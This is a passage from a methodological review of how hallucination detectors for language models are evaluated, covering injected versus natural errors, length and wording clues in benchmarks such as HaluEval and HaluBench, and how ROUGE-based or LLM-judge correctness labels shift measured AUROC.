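*Generating with Confidence* (2023) calls it problematic to judge a particular answer by a question-level score, and reports that answer-specific scores are more reliable. How much more reliable depends on where the answers come from. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) compared the two kinds of score on a model's own answers. GPT-5.1 answered each question about a database by writing five queries in SQL, a database language, and two samples agreed if their queries returned matching rows. In their data, the answer shown to the user was seldom the outlier, so entropy, the question-level score, lost little by ignoring which answer was shown. The share of samples agreeing with that answer beat entropy by only 0.006 to 0.019 in AUROC, across three evaluations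 and two ways of matching results.

In a paired test on questions the model knows, nearly every injected error differs from the model's sampled answers. The answer-specific score could then approach 1 while entropy stays at 0.5. Someone choosing between them based on this test would see a gap of almost 50 points, compared with less than 2 on the model's own answers.

### Planted errors in database queries

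No published study seems to have run the same sampling-based detector on both injected and natural errors from the same model, so the claim that injection inflates the score is based on argument rather than measurement. Venkat and Anjali come closest, testing a larger scoring system that includes sampling as one part.

The system decides whether to show an answer, show it with a warning or withhold it. Its score combines agreement among the five samples with checks such as whether the tables in the query exist and whether the returned rows contain the numbers in the written answer. A second model looks for problems that fixed rules can't catch, including unsupported claims.

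Venkat and Anjali took GPT-5.1's correct answers to questions from BIRD, a set of database questions, and planted eight kinds of error in them, 60 of each. If an error changed the query, they ran the new query and had the model rewrite its answer to fit the result. They also scored the same answers without the errors.

| Source of the wrong answers | Wrong answers withheld | Correct answers withheld |
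|---|---|---|
| Planted: four kinds, each with a fixed rule to catch it | 100% | 35–40% |
| Planted: date or year shifted | 90% | 42% |
| Planted: wrong calculation, such as an average for a sum | 75% | 38% |
| Planted: comparison or sort order reversed | 75% | 33% |
| Planted: part of the answer left out | 70% | 33% |
| GPT-5.1's own errors | 43.7% | 35.7% |

On the model's own errors, the system was barely more likely to withhold a wrong answer than a right one. Venkat and Anjali conclude that testing on planted errors overstates detection in real use, and they recommend reporting results for both planted errors and the model's own.

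We can learn little about sampling in particular from this gap, though. The designers had anticipated the four kinds of error in the first row and had a rule for each. GPT-5.1 rarely invented a table on BIRD, but invented tables made up an eighth of the planted errors. Some of the gap therefore comes from planting errors that the system was built to catch.

Faulty labels are a less likely explanation. A language model labelled GPT-5.1's answers as right or wrong. When Venkat and Anjali relabelled the answers with a rebuilt version of that labeller, 114 changed from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong, but the system's AUROC only rose from 0.624 to 0.631.

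Other figures in the paper give a rough estimate for sampling alone. Venkat and Anjali also tested a simple detector that withholds an answer unless at least three of the five samples match it, counting the answer itself. On BIRD, it withheld 32.9% of GPT-5.1's wrong answers and 6.3% of its correct ones.

To see how this detector would do on injected errors, start with how firmly the model held its correct answers. At least four samples matched on 78.9% of all questions, and 81.3% of those answers were right. Overall, 72.9% of answers were right. So the share of correct answers with at least four matching samples was

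$$\frac{0.789 \times 0.813}{0.729} \approx 0.88$$

If someone alters one of these answers so that its query returns different rows, at least three of the other four samples still have the original result. At most two of the five can match, counting the altered answer itself, so the detector withholds it. The detector should therefore catch at least about 88% of errors injected into randomly chosen correct answers, compared with 33% of the model's own errors. It withholds the same 6.3% of correct answers in both cases.

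Venkat and Anjali didn't run this test. The estimate applies only to alterations that the matching program can detect. The program would miss a wrong number in the written answer if the query stayed the same. It would also miss a deleted column, because it counts two results as matching if the only difference is that one has extra columns.

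## What surface clues do constructed test sets give away?

Whoever writes the injected errors may also make them longer than the right answers or phrase them differently. Length and phrasing are then surface clues, meaning features that separate wrong answers from right ones in a test set but have no bearing on whether an answer is true. A detector that relies on surface clues can do very well on the test set and fail in use, where one model writes both the right and the wrong answers.

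### How ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's wrong answers

For the question-answering part of the benchmark, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *HaluEval*, took 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, along with the reference answers and supporting text from Wikipedia. They produced a wrong answer to each question in three steps:

1. ChatGPT received the question, the right answer and the supporting text, with instructions to write a plausible but false answer. In the worked example, "U.S. Highway 60" becomes "U.S. Highway 70". The instructions describe four ways to go wrong: contradicting the text, misunderstanding the question, being too general or too specific, and drawing a conclusion that the text doesn't support.
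2. ChatGPT wrote a second wrong answer, this time after receiving the instructions in pieces over a conversation.
3. ChatGPT compared the two and kept the more plausible one.

The right answers came straight from HotpotQA, so the right and wrong answers had different authors. HotpotQA's answers are often only a word or a name, such as "Conservative" for a politician's party. The instructions allowed the wrong answer to be about five words longer than the right one, so a one-word right answer could be paired with a wrong answer of about six words.

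Li and colleagues then showed language models one answer at a time and asked whether it was hallucinated. ChatGPT was right 62.6% of the time, and Claude 2, the best model, was right 69.8% of the time. Guessing would give about 50%. They suggested the task was hard because the false answers looked similar to the true ones.

HaluEval also has 5,000 human-labelled ordinary ChatGPT replies to user requests. Li and colleagues kept the requests for which three ChatGPT replies were least alike, so this part of the benchmark probably has few errors that a model repeats every time.

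### A rule that only counts characters

The wrong answers were easy to spot by their length. Friel and Sanyal (2023), in *ChainPoll*, found that wrong answers averaged 66 characters, compared with 14 for right answers. About 90% of the right answers were under 25 characters, compared with only 5% of the wrong ones.

One HaluEval question, reprinted in *Lynx* (2024), asks which city two skyscrapers are in. The wrong answer is a full sentence that repeats both addresses and places them in Albany, New York. It has 67 characters, while the correct answer, "New York City", has 13.

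Friel and Sanyal remark that it would be trivial to design a metric that separates right answers from wrong ones. By their figures, a detector that flags every answer of 25 characters or more would catch 95% of the wrong answers and flag 10% of the right ones. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy would be 92.5%, about 23 points higher than Claude 2's.

The AUROC of this yes-or-no rule follows from comparing pairs of one wrong and one right answer:

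- The rule flags the wrong answer and not the right one in 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of pairs.
- It treats both answers the same in 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 14% of pairs, which count as half.

The AUROC is therefore 0.855 + 0.07 = 0.925. The rule doesn't need the question, the target model or any knowledge of the world.

Friel and Sanyal's paper calls for some caution because they worked for Galileo Technologies, which sells hallucination detection, and the paper promotes a rival benchmark on which the company's own method comes first. They also describe HaluEval's right answers as ordinary ChatGPT output, but Li and colleagues took them from HotpotQA. However, HaluEval is public, so anyone can check the lengths, and the instructions given to ChatGPT would probably produce a difference in this direction.

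### A control that sees the reference answer

*PARALLAX*, a preprint by Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), is a much larger study of such clues. It covers 22 detection methods, 12 openly available models and six datasets, but they ran all 22 methods only on Llama 3.3 70B. They tested the other 11 models with only four methods on two datasets.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu call HaluEval, MedHallu (medicine), TruthfulQA and a set of legal questions "teacher-forced", meaning that the answer text is supplied to the model. They treat the other two datasets, RAGTruth and HaluBench, as "live", meaning that the model answers freely. They say the teacher-forced datasets put a right and a wrong answer in the same prompt, but Li and colleagues showed one answer at a time in their HaluEval recognition test.

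To measure how much the wording gives away, they built a control called TxtEmb. It turns each text into a list of word weights, with rarer words counting for more (a method called TF-IDF), and computes how closely two lists match:

$$s = \cos\big(\text{tfidf}(r_{\text{hal}}),\ \text{tfidf}(r_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

Here $r_{\text{hal}}$ is the hallucinated answer and $r_{\text{ref}}$ the reference answer. TxtEmb had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on the legal questions, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA.

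Taken literally, the formula gives one number per question, so it can't rank a right answer above a wrong one to the same question. Presumably the control compares each answer it scores with the reference answer. Under either reading, it uses the reference answer, which a deployed detector wouldn't have and which would be enough to grade the answer directly.

This makes 0.98 weaker evidence of a surface clue than it seems. "U.S. Highway 60" and "U.S. Highway 70" have the same length and form, so nobody could tell which is wrong without knowing something about the road. TxtEmb can, because "U.S. Highway 60" matches the reference exactly. TxtEmb could therefore score almost perfectly on a dataset made entirely of such pairs, even though the dataset would have no surface clues. The length rule is better evidence that HaluEval has a surface clue, because it uses only the answer.

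### A probe that fell from 0.96 to 0.62

Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own detector, DRIFT, is a probe that takes the model's internal vectors at four depths in the network, averages them over the answer's tokens at each depth, and uses the differences between depths. With Llama 3.3 70B, it has 49,164 inputs per answer. The HaluEval sample has only 500 answers, 400 of them for training, so a classifier with that many inputs could easily pick up on length or phrasing.

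The table shows AUROC for some of the methods on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Method | Trained on labelled answers | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TxtEmb (control) | no | 0.98 | 0.69 | – | 0.77 |
| DRIFT | yes | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| HaMI | yes | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| SAPLMA | yes | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Activation variance, 10 samples | yes | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
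| INSIDE (EigenScore) | no | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI, 10 samples | no | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

They then re-ran DRIFT on HaluEval with answers generated live, and its AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. They conclude that the artefact accounts for most of the original score.

That is plausible, but besides changing the wording, the re-run also replaced injected errors with natural ones, which may be harder to recognise even when the style is the same. The drop of 0.34 combines both effects. To separate them, researchers would need to test injected errors written in the model's own style.

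The starting figure is also uncertain. DRIFT's score on HaluEval is 0.96 in the main results, 0.91 in a table of verification checks, and 0.64 in a table of how well probes transfer between datasets. The paper doesn't explain the differences. If 0.64 were the right baseline, live generation would have made almost no difference.

The artefact analysis has other problems. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's rule is to mark any result within 0.05 of the control as suspect, but in the main table they leave DRIFT's 0.96 unmarked and list it as the best artefact-free result on HaluEval. They also say that TxtEmb explains 81% of the variance in the methods' scores on teacher-forced data. But TxtEmb has only one value per dataset, while the methods' scores on HaluEval range from 0.43 to 1.00, so it can't explain most of the variation in the main table.

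### The clue did not help SelfCheckGPT

SelfCheckGPT scored 0.43 on HaluEval and 0.54 on RAGTruth, so whatever raised the scores of DRIFT and HaMI on HaluEval didn't raise this detector's. That makes sense, because SelfCheckGPT compares an answer with samples using a fixed formula. It isn't trained on labelled answers, so it can't learn, as a classifier can, that long answers tend to be wrong. Training doesn't guarantee that a detector will use this clue, though, since SAPLMA, another trained probe, scored only 0.54 on HaluEval.

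A score below chance is still surprising, since the samples should contradict an injected error whenever Llama can answer the question correctly. Llama may be unable to answer many of HotpotQA's questions, which could explain part of the result. The format of the answers may also have hurt the detector. Other text can't clearly support or contradict a one-word answer like "Conservative", and the NLI variant discards the "neutral" outcome, so its score for such an answer may mean very little. The wrong answers are more often full sentences, which an NLI model handles better.

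Surface clues could inflate the results of other sampling-based detectors, even those that need no training. SelfCheckGPT's *n*-gram variant scores an answer by its rarest word, and a ten-word answer has ten times as many chances to include a rare word as a one-word answer. HaluEval's wrong answers tend to be longer, so this variant would tend to give them higher scores regardless of their content.

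The sampling results in *PARALLAX* need checking because its reproducibility appendix gives a temperature of 0 for all generation. Ten samples at that temperature would be almost identical, so SelfCheckGPT would in effect be comparing each answer with a single greedy answer. INSIDE would have almost no spread to measure, which would be consistent with its score of 0.50 on four of the six datasets.

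But activation variance, a classifier trained on how much the internal vectors vary across ten samples, also depends on differences between samples. It scored 0.78 on RAGTruth and 0.82 on HaluBench, which it could hardly do if the samples were identical, so either the stated temperature or these scores must be wrong.

The 0.78 also contradicts the paper's text, which puts every method between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth and calls that dataset unsolved. A method called PRISM falls below that range, at 0.39. If the 0.78 is correct, a method that uses repeated samples is by far the best on RAGTruth, which would change the paper's conclusion about repeated sampling.

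The same method scored 0.27 on TruthfulQA. Hussain and Kantarcioglu say this is because the false answers there are confident myths, on which the model varies little. That fits Tan and colleagues' findings on self-consistent errors. But a classifier trained on labelled TruthfulQA answers should have learned that low variance goes with errors there, so 0.27 is odd as well.

### Who wrote the "live" answers?

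*PARALLAX* describes HaluBench as freely generated answers that an automated judge has labelled. *Lynx*, which introduced HaluBench, describes something quite different:

| Source of the answers | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval's question-answering set | 10,000 | 67% |
| Reference answers from four other question sets, half of them altered by GPT-4o | 4,000 | 27% |
| RAGTruth | 900 | 6% |

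Two thirds of HaluBench comes from HaluEval and has the same length clue. In another 4,000 examples, GPT-4o changed each reference answer as little as possible while making it conflict with the source text, which should leave fewer clues than HaluEval's method. Only the RAGTruth portion consists of answers that models wrote in the ordinary way.

This would explain why TxtEmb scores 0.77 on HaluBench, even though the paper says it is at chance on live data. TxtEmb has no score on RAGTruth, the other live dataset. It would also explain why a DRIFT probe trained only on HaluEval scored 0.725 on HaluBench, the best transfer between any two of the datasets. The paper's main evidence that trained probes work is the 0.91 that DRIFT and SAPLMA score on HaluBench, but much of that score may come from the same kind of artefact the paper criticises. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 500 of HaluBench's answers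 and don't give the answers' sources, so we can't tell how much.

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) has natural errors, but they occur in answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2, none of which is among the 12 models in *PARALLAX*. If Llama 3.3 70B generates the samples and GPT-4 or Llama 2 wrote the answer, SelfCheckGPT is using one model to check another. That is a reasonable thing to test, but it doesn't show whether a model's samples reveal its own mistakes. Having Llama 3.3 write new answers would make the human labels useless, because they apply to the old text.

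The live re-run of HaluEval used the model's own answers, but Hussain and Kantarcioglu report its results only for DRIFT. The same re-run with SelfCheckGPT would have been more useful for judging sampling.

### Natural errors can come with clues too

RAGTruth's six models made errors at very different rates. Each wrote 2,965 answers.

| Model that wrote the answer | Answers with an error | Share |
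|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 401 | 14% |
| GPT-4 | 406 | 14% |
| Llama 2 70B | 1,395 | 47% |
| Llama 2 13B | 1,677 | 57% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,832 | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 1,953 | 66% |

A detector that flagged every answer not written by an OpenAI model would flag 89% of the answers with errors and 49% of those without, for an AUROC of 0.70. The task is also a clue, since 69% of the models' descriptions of businesses from structured data contained errors, compared with about 30% of their news summaries and answers to questions. Niu and colleagues' counts imply that a detector could reach an AUROC of about 0.84 without checking any statements, by giving each answer the error rate for its combination of model and task.

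Cherif's pooled results had the same problem because error rates differed so much between question sets. Computing AUROC separately for each model and task, then averaging, fixes this. A detector that only identifies which model wrote an answer would then score 0.5.

Old model output can contain other surface clues. Friel and Sanyal looked at SummEval, a set of news summaries by models much weaker than ChatGPT. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, was good at finding the bad summaries when a stronger model computed it, but this advantage disappeared when the same strong model also wrote the summaries.

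Friel and Sanyal also noticed that some of the accurate GPT-3 biographies in Manakul and colleagues' test set were Wikipedia pages that GPT-3 had memorised word for word, though they don't say how many. They warn that these pages make probability-based detectors look better than they are. The pages could help sampling-based detectors too, because a model will tend to reproduce memorised text in every sample. Consistency does indicate accuracy in these cases, but few users ask a model for text it has memorised.

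### What a text-only control should see

A fair control gets the question and the answer but not the reference answer or any output from the target model. The simplest control uses only length. A stronger one is a classifier trained on the words of labelled answers and tested on questions that weren't in its training set. Both answers to a question must be in the training set or both in the test set. Otherwise the classifier may memorise the right answer in training and use it to accept that answer or reject the other one in testing. If the test set mixes models or tasks, the control should also get labels for the model or task behind each answer.

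If the control scores close to 0.5, the wording is of little use for telling correct answers from errors, at least to that kind of classifier. A high score means that a detector could do well without detecting errors, but not that it does so. For example, SAPLMA's 0.54 on HaluEval is far below what length alone achieves, so it can't have relied much on length.

Researchers can test whether a detector depends on a clue by holding that clue fixed. By Friel and Sanyal's percentages, HaluEval has about 9,000 right answers and 500 wrong ones under 25 characters. Those are enough to calculate an AUROC, and a detector that mainly measures length should do much worse on them than on the full set. Right and wrong answers in this group may still differ somewhat in length, so narrower bands would be better if enough wrong answers remain. This method works only for clues that researchers have thought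 of. Matching the style of injected errors to the model's own answers removes more clues at once, though the labels can still depend on length if the marking method favours short answers.

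## How much do the correctness labels change the result?

A model's own errors come without labels, so researchers have to mark each answer right or wrong before they can test a detector. The marking method can change which detector looks best.

### How researchers mark answers

The cheapest method counts shared words. ROUGE-L, a measure designed for summaries, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference answer, with gaps allowed. If the sequence has *L* words, the answer *n* and the reference *m*, then precision is *L*/*n* and recall is *L*/*m*. The usual score is their harmonic mean, F1:

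$$F_1 = \frac{2L}{n+m}$$

Researchers then choose a threshold and count every answer below it as wrong.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of how this marking affects hallucination detection, gives an example. A model was asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, and the reference answer was "1813". The model replied, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." Only one of the reply's 12 words is in the reference, so its F1 is 2/(12 + 1), or 0.15, and it is marked wrong at a threshold of 0.3.

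With a one-word reference, every answer of six or more words fails at that threshold, whatever its content. Many studies have used stricter thresholds. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) lists a threshold of 0.5 for Kuhn and colleagues' first paper on semantic entropy and for INSIDE. At 0.5, an answer can have at most three words to pass against a one-word reference.

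Wrong answers can also pass. "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the correct answer, "24 episodes", because half the words match. Using recall alone removes the penalty for length, but a model can then pass by listing several guesses. ROUGE-2, which counts pairs of words, can reject correct one-word answers. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* that the standard software returns zero if either text has only one word, so "Paris" fails even when the reference is "Paris".

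Another option is an LLM judge, a model that takes the question, the reference answer and the answer to mark, and outputs whether the two answers mean the same thing. Farquhar and colleagues used this method for their headline results, so the problems with word overlap don't apply to those results. People can also mark the answers, but this is slow and expensive, and they don't always agree.

### The same answers with two sets of labels

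*The Illusion of Progress* tested detectors on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, using about 3,600 to 4,200 questions from each of NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD. Each model generated ten samples per question at temperature 1 and one answer at temperature 0.1. The researchers marked the temperature 0.1 answer for correctness twice, once with ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.3 and once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The table shows AUROC for the two cases that differ most clearly.

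| Score | Mistral, NQ-Open: ROUGE | Mistral, NQ-Open: judge | Llama, TriviaQA: ROUGE | Llama, TriviaQA: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.769 | 0.832 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 | 0.752 | 0.734 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.733 | 0.789 |
| Length of the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 | 0.760 | 0.691 |
| Average length of the samples | 0.890 | 0.643 | 0.771 | 0.743 |

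With ROUGE labels, the length of Mistral's answer predicts errors on NQ-Open better than any real detector. With the judge's labels, semantic entropy is best. Mistral's accuracy on these questions is 7.8% according to ROUGE and 39.0% according to the judge, so at least 31% of the answers must have been marked correct by the judge and wrong by ROUGE.

Semantic entropy and perplexity scored higher under the judge on Llama's TriviaQA answers, and their averages over Llama's three question sets also rose slightly. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that all the methods drop steeply under the judge.

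The drop of up to 45.9% reported in the abstract is also too large. On NQ-Open with Mistral, perplexity's AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The difference, 0.268, is 45.9% of the lower score, but drops are usually calculated from the higher one, which gives 31%. Neither percentage means much, because an AUROC of 0.5 is chance. Measured from 0.5, perplexity lost about three quarters of its advantage.

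The 0.852 itself may be misleading. Mistral's longer answers tended to have lower perplexity (a correlation of −0.42), and ROUGE tends to mark long answers wrong. Treating high perplexity as a sign of error should therefore have given an AUROC below 0.5. None of the paper's AUROCs is below 0.5, although several are within 0.02 of it. The researchers may have reversed any score whose AUROC was below 0.5, as Cherif did with semantic entropy. If so, 0.852 is the result for treating *low* perplexity as a sign of error.

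Showing the models five examples of short answers narrowed the gap. Mistral's perplexity on NQ-Open then scored 0.804 with ROUGE and 0.632 with the judge, a difference of 17 points, down from 27.

### Does length reveal errors under better labels?

Length still did fairly well with the judge's labels when the models had seen the examples. For Llama, the variation in length across the ten samples had an average AUROC of 0.751, compared with 0.773 for semantic entropy. For Mistral, average sample length scored 0.713 and semantic entropy 0.732. Without the examples, semantic entropy scored 7 to 8 points higher than the best length measure for both models.

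Some of this may come from refusals, which the study counted as errors. Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions after seeing the examples, and these refusals made up about 27% of its errors there. A refusal is usually a full sentence, while an answer may be just a name, so length can pick out refusals without detecting any false statement. Refusals can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral refused only 11 TriviaQA questions and answer length still scored 0.729.

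Santilli and colleagues found less of a signal in answer length. They tested eight detectors on four models and four question sets, using seven marking methods. Length was competitive with the other detectors when they marked answers by shared words or similar vectors, but ranked last when judging models marked them. Their prompt asked for one brief but complete sentence, which probably made the answers more uniform in length.

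### Checking the labels against people's judgements

For *The Illusion of Progress*, three people marked each of 200 Mistral answers from NQ-Open. The paper reports precision and recall for both marking methods, and agreement with the human labels of 0.723 for the judge and 0.142 for ROUGE. These figures fit Cohen's kappa and the following counts:

| | Marked wrong by ROUGE | Marked wrong by the judge |
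|---|---|---|
| 70 answers that people marked wrong | 67 | 67 |
| 130 answers that people marked right | 100 | 24 |

Both methods caught nearly all the errors, but ROUGE also failed most of the correct answers. (The paper's text credits ROUGE with high precision and says that it misses many errors, which is the reverse of what its own figures show.)

The researchers measured these agreement rates on answers they chose because ROUGE and the judge conflicted, so that they could study ROUGE's errors. On a random sample, both methods would probably agree with people more often.

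Santilli and colleagues used a random sample of 450 answers from Qwen2.5 7B, 150 from each of three question sets, and had four people mark each answer. Models used as judges agreed best with people, followed by ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 1, which requires every word of the reference to appear in the right order. Most other word-overlap and vector methods did poorly, and some agreed with people no more than expected by chance because their thresholds were badly chosen.

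### What label errors do to AUROC

Labelling mistakes have very different effects depending on whether they are related to the detector's score.

Start with mistakes that are unrelated to it. Let α be the share of answers labelled wrong that are really right, β the share labelled right that are really wrong, and *A* the AUROC with true labels. Now draw one answer labelled wrong and one labelled right:

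- With probability (1 − α)(1 − β), both labels are correct. The answer labelled wrong gets the higher score with probability *A*.
- With probability αβ, both labels are mistaken. The real error is the answer labelled right, so the probability becomes 1 − *A*.
- Otherwise, one label is mistaken. The two answers are then both right or both wrong, and the probability is ½.

Adding these up gives

$$\text{measured AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-\alpha-\beta)\left(A-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

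Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, proved an equivalent formula for training classifiers on mislabelled data. If a tenth of the labels in each group are wrong, an AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74. Every detector's AUROC moves towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so a large enough test set still ranks the detectors correctly, as long as the fractions of wrong labels in the two groups, α and β, add up to less than 1.

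Random labelling mistakes lower AUROC more when few of the model's answers are wrong. If 15% of all labels are flipped at random, an AUROC of 0.80 falls to 0.71 when half the answers are wrong, but to 0.61 when only 10% are, because most of the answers labelled wrong are then actually right. Ielanskyi and colleagues give a simpler formula, *A*(1 − 2*p*) + *p*, where *A* is the AUROC with correct labels and *p* is the flip rate. It gives 0.71 in both cases, but is exact only when right and wrong answers are equally common.

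Labelling mistakes that are related to a detector's score can raise its measured AUROC. For example, a test set might have 50 right and 50 wrong answers, with 25 long ones in each group. A detector that gives long answers an error score of 1 and short ones 0 is useless here, and its true AUROC is 0.5. If the marking method labels all 50 wrong answers and the 25 long right ones as wrong, the group labelled wrong has 50 long answers and 25 short ones, and the group labelled right has 25 short ones. The detector then ranks two thirds of the pairs correctly and ties on the rest. Ties count as half, so its measured AUROC is 2/3 + 1/6, or about 0.83.

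A perfect detector also gets 0.83 with these labels, because it correctly gives the 25 mislabelled answers a low score. Readers could not distinguish the two detectors by their results. A detector that preferred long answers would get 0.17, although it is no worse than the first detector.

These two effects could explain semantic entropy's results. On Mistral's NQ-Open answers, ROUGE marked so many long correct answers wrong that it raised the results of scores related to length. On Llama's TriviaQA answers, the two marking methods gave closer accuracy figures (58.8% and 71.1%), and ROUGE's mistakes may have been more like random label flips, which would have lowered semantic entropy's result.

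Besides length, another possible link is unusual wording, which Santilli and colleagues suggest could both raise a detector's score and reduce an answer's overlap with the reference. They also warn against marking the answers with an LLM that is part of the detector.

### Choosing the labels that suit a detector

Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how far a researcher could improve a score's ranking by choosing the marking method afterwards. They compared 14 scores across several models and question sets. When marks were averaged over several judges, perplexity ranked in the top three in 12.5% of the tests. With the most favourable marking method, this rose to 44.4%. The share rose from 12.5% to 33.3% for semantic entropy without length adjustment, and from 31.2% to 56.2% for plain answer length.

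A judge's verdict also depends on the prompt, the model and the random sampling of its reply. With a single judge, the standard deviation of the measured AUROC reached 0.04, which is larger than many differences between detectors. Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend computing AUROC separately for each of several judges and averaging the results. Averaging over four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten reduced it little further. Averaging doesn't correct mistakes that all the judges share.

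### TRIVIA+: measuring the effect of faulty labels

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, built a benchmark called TRIVIA+ from answers that models wrote using a supplied source text. They wanted it to meet seven criteria, and found that none of 23 earlier benchmarks met them all:

- The errors are natural, not injected.
- People have checked the test labels.
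- The source texts are long.
- The training labels include versions with realistic mistakes.
- The errors include both statements that contradict the source and statements it doesn't support.
- Several models wrote the answers.
- The questions come from several domains.

The benchmark has 3,224 answers from three models, and 35% contain an error. To find more errors, Chen and colleagues kept only questions on which the largest model's answer had a ROUGE score below 0.1. This could favour errors that look very different from the reference answer. They report that detectors do about equally well on answers scoring below 0.01 and on those between 0.01 and 0.1, but that comparison can't show how the detectors would do on the answers left out.

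Eighteen annotators labelled the answers sentence by sentence. For the first third of the data, two people labelled each sentence, with two more if they disagreed and another two if there was still no clear majority. Chen and colleagues then removed the weakest annotators and had three people label each of the remaining answers. One unsupported sentence makes the whole answer count as an error. For example, an answer about the Battle of Gettysburg fails because it gives a casualty figure that isn't in the source, whether or not the figure is true. Even careful human labels contain mistakes, since a single annotator was right about 77% of the time and agreement among three was 0.46 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people.

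The researchers then scored the same detectors against deliberately worse test labels. The table gives F1, the harmonic mean of a detector's precision and recall. Flagging every answer would give an F1 of about 0.52 against the final human labels.

| Test labels | SelfCheckGPT | Judge | Judge with three examples | Fine-tuned Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final human labels | 0.675 | 0.694 | 0.692 | 0.663 |
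| Labels from an LLM judge | 0.763 | – | 0.929 | 0.708 |
| 15% flipped at random | 0.611 | 0.609 | 0.613 | 0.620 |
| 15% replaced by selected annotators' dissenting labels | 0.678 | 0.680 | 0.682 | 0.664 |
| 15% replaced by randomly chosen dissenting labels | 0.644 | 0.651 | 0.636 | 0.612 |

The judge in the column headings is a detector, so it is given the source text but no reference answer. Its F1 with three examples rises to 0.929 when an LLM judge supplies the labels, even though those labels are wrong about a quarter of the time. The labeller used the same basic prompt and apparently the same model, so this result mostly measures how often a judge agrees with itself. SelfCheckGPT, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet here, also gained nearly 9 points.

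Randomly flipping labels lowered every result, as expected, but it also moved the fine-tuned model from last place to first. Random mistakes preserve the ranking for AUROC on a large test set, but these are F1 scores on 645 answers. Mistakes in the training labels also lowered the fine-tuned model's F1 on the human labels, from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.643.

With the human labels, the plain judge had the highest F1, even though Chen and colleagues chose the thresholds for SelfCheckGPT and the fine-tuned model on the test set, which favours those two. SelfCheckGPT had a higher AUROC than the judge, 0.795 against 0.766, but the judge only answers yes or no, so it can't rank the answers within each group. On source texts over 5,000 characters, the judge's F1 was 0.621 and SelfCheckGPT's was 0.508. On the question-answering part of RAGTruth, the judge's AUROC was 0.825 and SelfCheckGPT's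 was 0.586. Both benchmarks supply the source text, so the judge can check an answer against it. It couldn't do this for a question asked without a source text.

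## Do results on injected errors carry over to natural ones?

Labelling a model's own errors is slow and expensive, so injected errors would be a useful substitute if they gave much the same test results. Few researchers have checked this by running one detector on both kinds of error. Most of the existing comparisons come from translation, code review and writing based on supplied sources, and use detectors that don't measure disagreement between samples. They show which results tend to hold when the errors change, but not how much injection inflates the scores of sampling-based detectors. Those detectors have an extra advantage on injected errors because a model's samples tend to contradict an error the model didn't make.

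### Choosing between detectors

A developer picking the best of several detectors needs only their ranking to carry over, not their exact scores. *HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) tested this on machine translation. Professional translators annotated the output of Meta's NLLB-200 model in 18 translation directions, marking hallucinations (content unrelated to the source sentence) and omissions (source content missing from the translation).

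The translators also annotated output from a deliberately damaged copy of NLLB. To damage it, the researchers took the layers that carry information from the source sentence into the translation and multiplied their output by 0.3. The damaged model made more errors overall. These errors are elicited rather than injected, because nobody chose the individual mistakes.

The table shows five of the eight detectors in the comparison, none of which uses sampling. Each score is the share of translation pairs that the detector ranks correctly by severity, so it works much like AUROC.

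| Detector | Hallucinations: natural | Hallucinations: damaged model | Omissions: natural | Omissions: damaged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq-Logprob (probability of the translation) | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| ALTI (how much the translation relies on the source) | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| ALTIᵀ (how much of the source the translation uses) | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| LaBSE (similarity of the two texts' vectors) | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
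| XNLI (entailment in both directions) | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Someone who relied on the damaged model would choose ALTI for hallucinations and XNLI for omissions. On natural errors, those detectors score 5 and 12 points below the best detector. ALTI's higher ranking on the damaged model makes sense because ALTI measures the influence of the source, which the damage weakens.

Dale and colleagues conclude that results from a damaged model probably don't transfer. That seems right for choosing the best detector, but the overall ranking transferred better. Across all eight detectors, the rank correlation between natural and damaged-model scores is about 0.65 for hallucinations and 0.81 for omissions, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

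They also repeated the comparison with equal numbers of each type of error from each text source and translation direction. The correlation for hallucinations then rises to about 0.95, so much of the earlier change in ranking probably came from a different mix of cases. For omissions, the correlation falls to about 0.67, and XNLI still wrongly ranks above ALTIᵀ.

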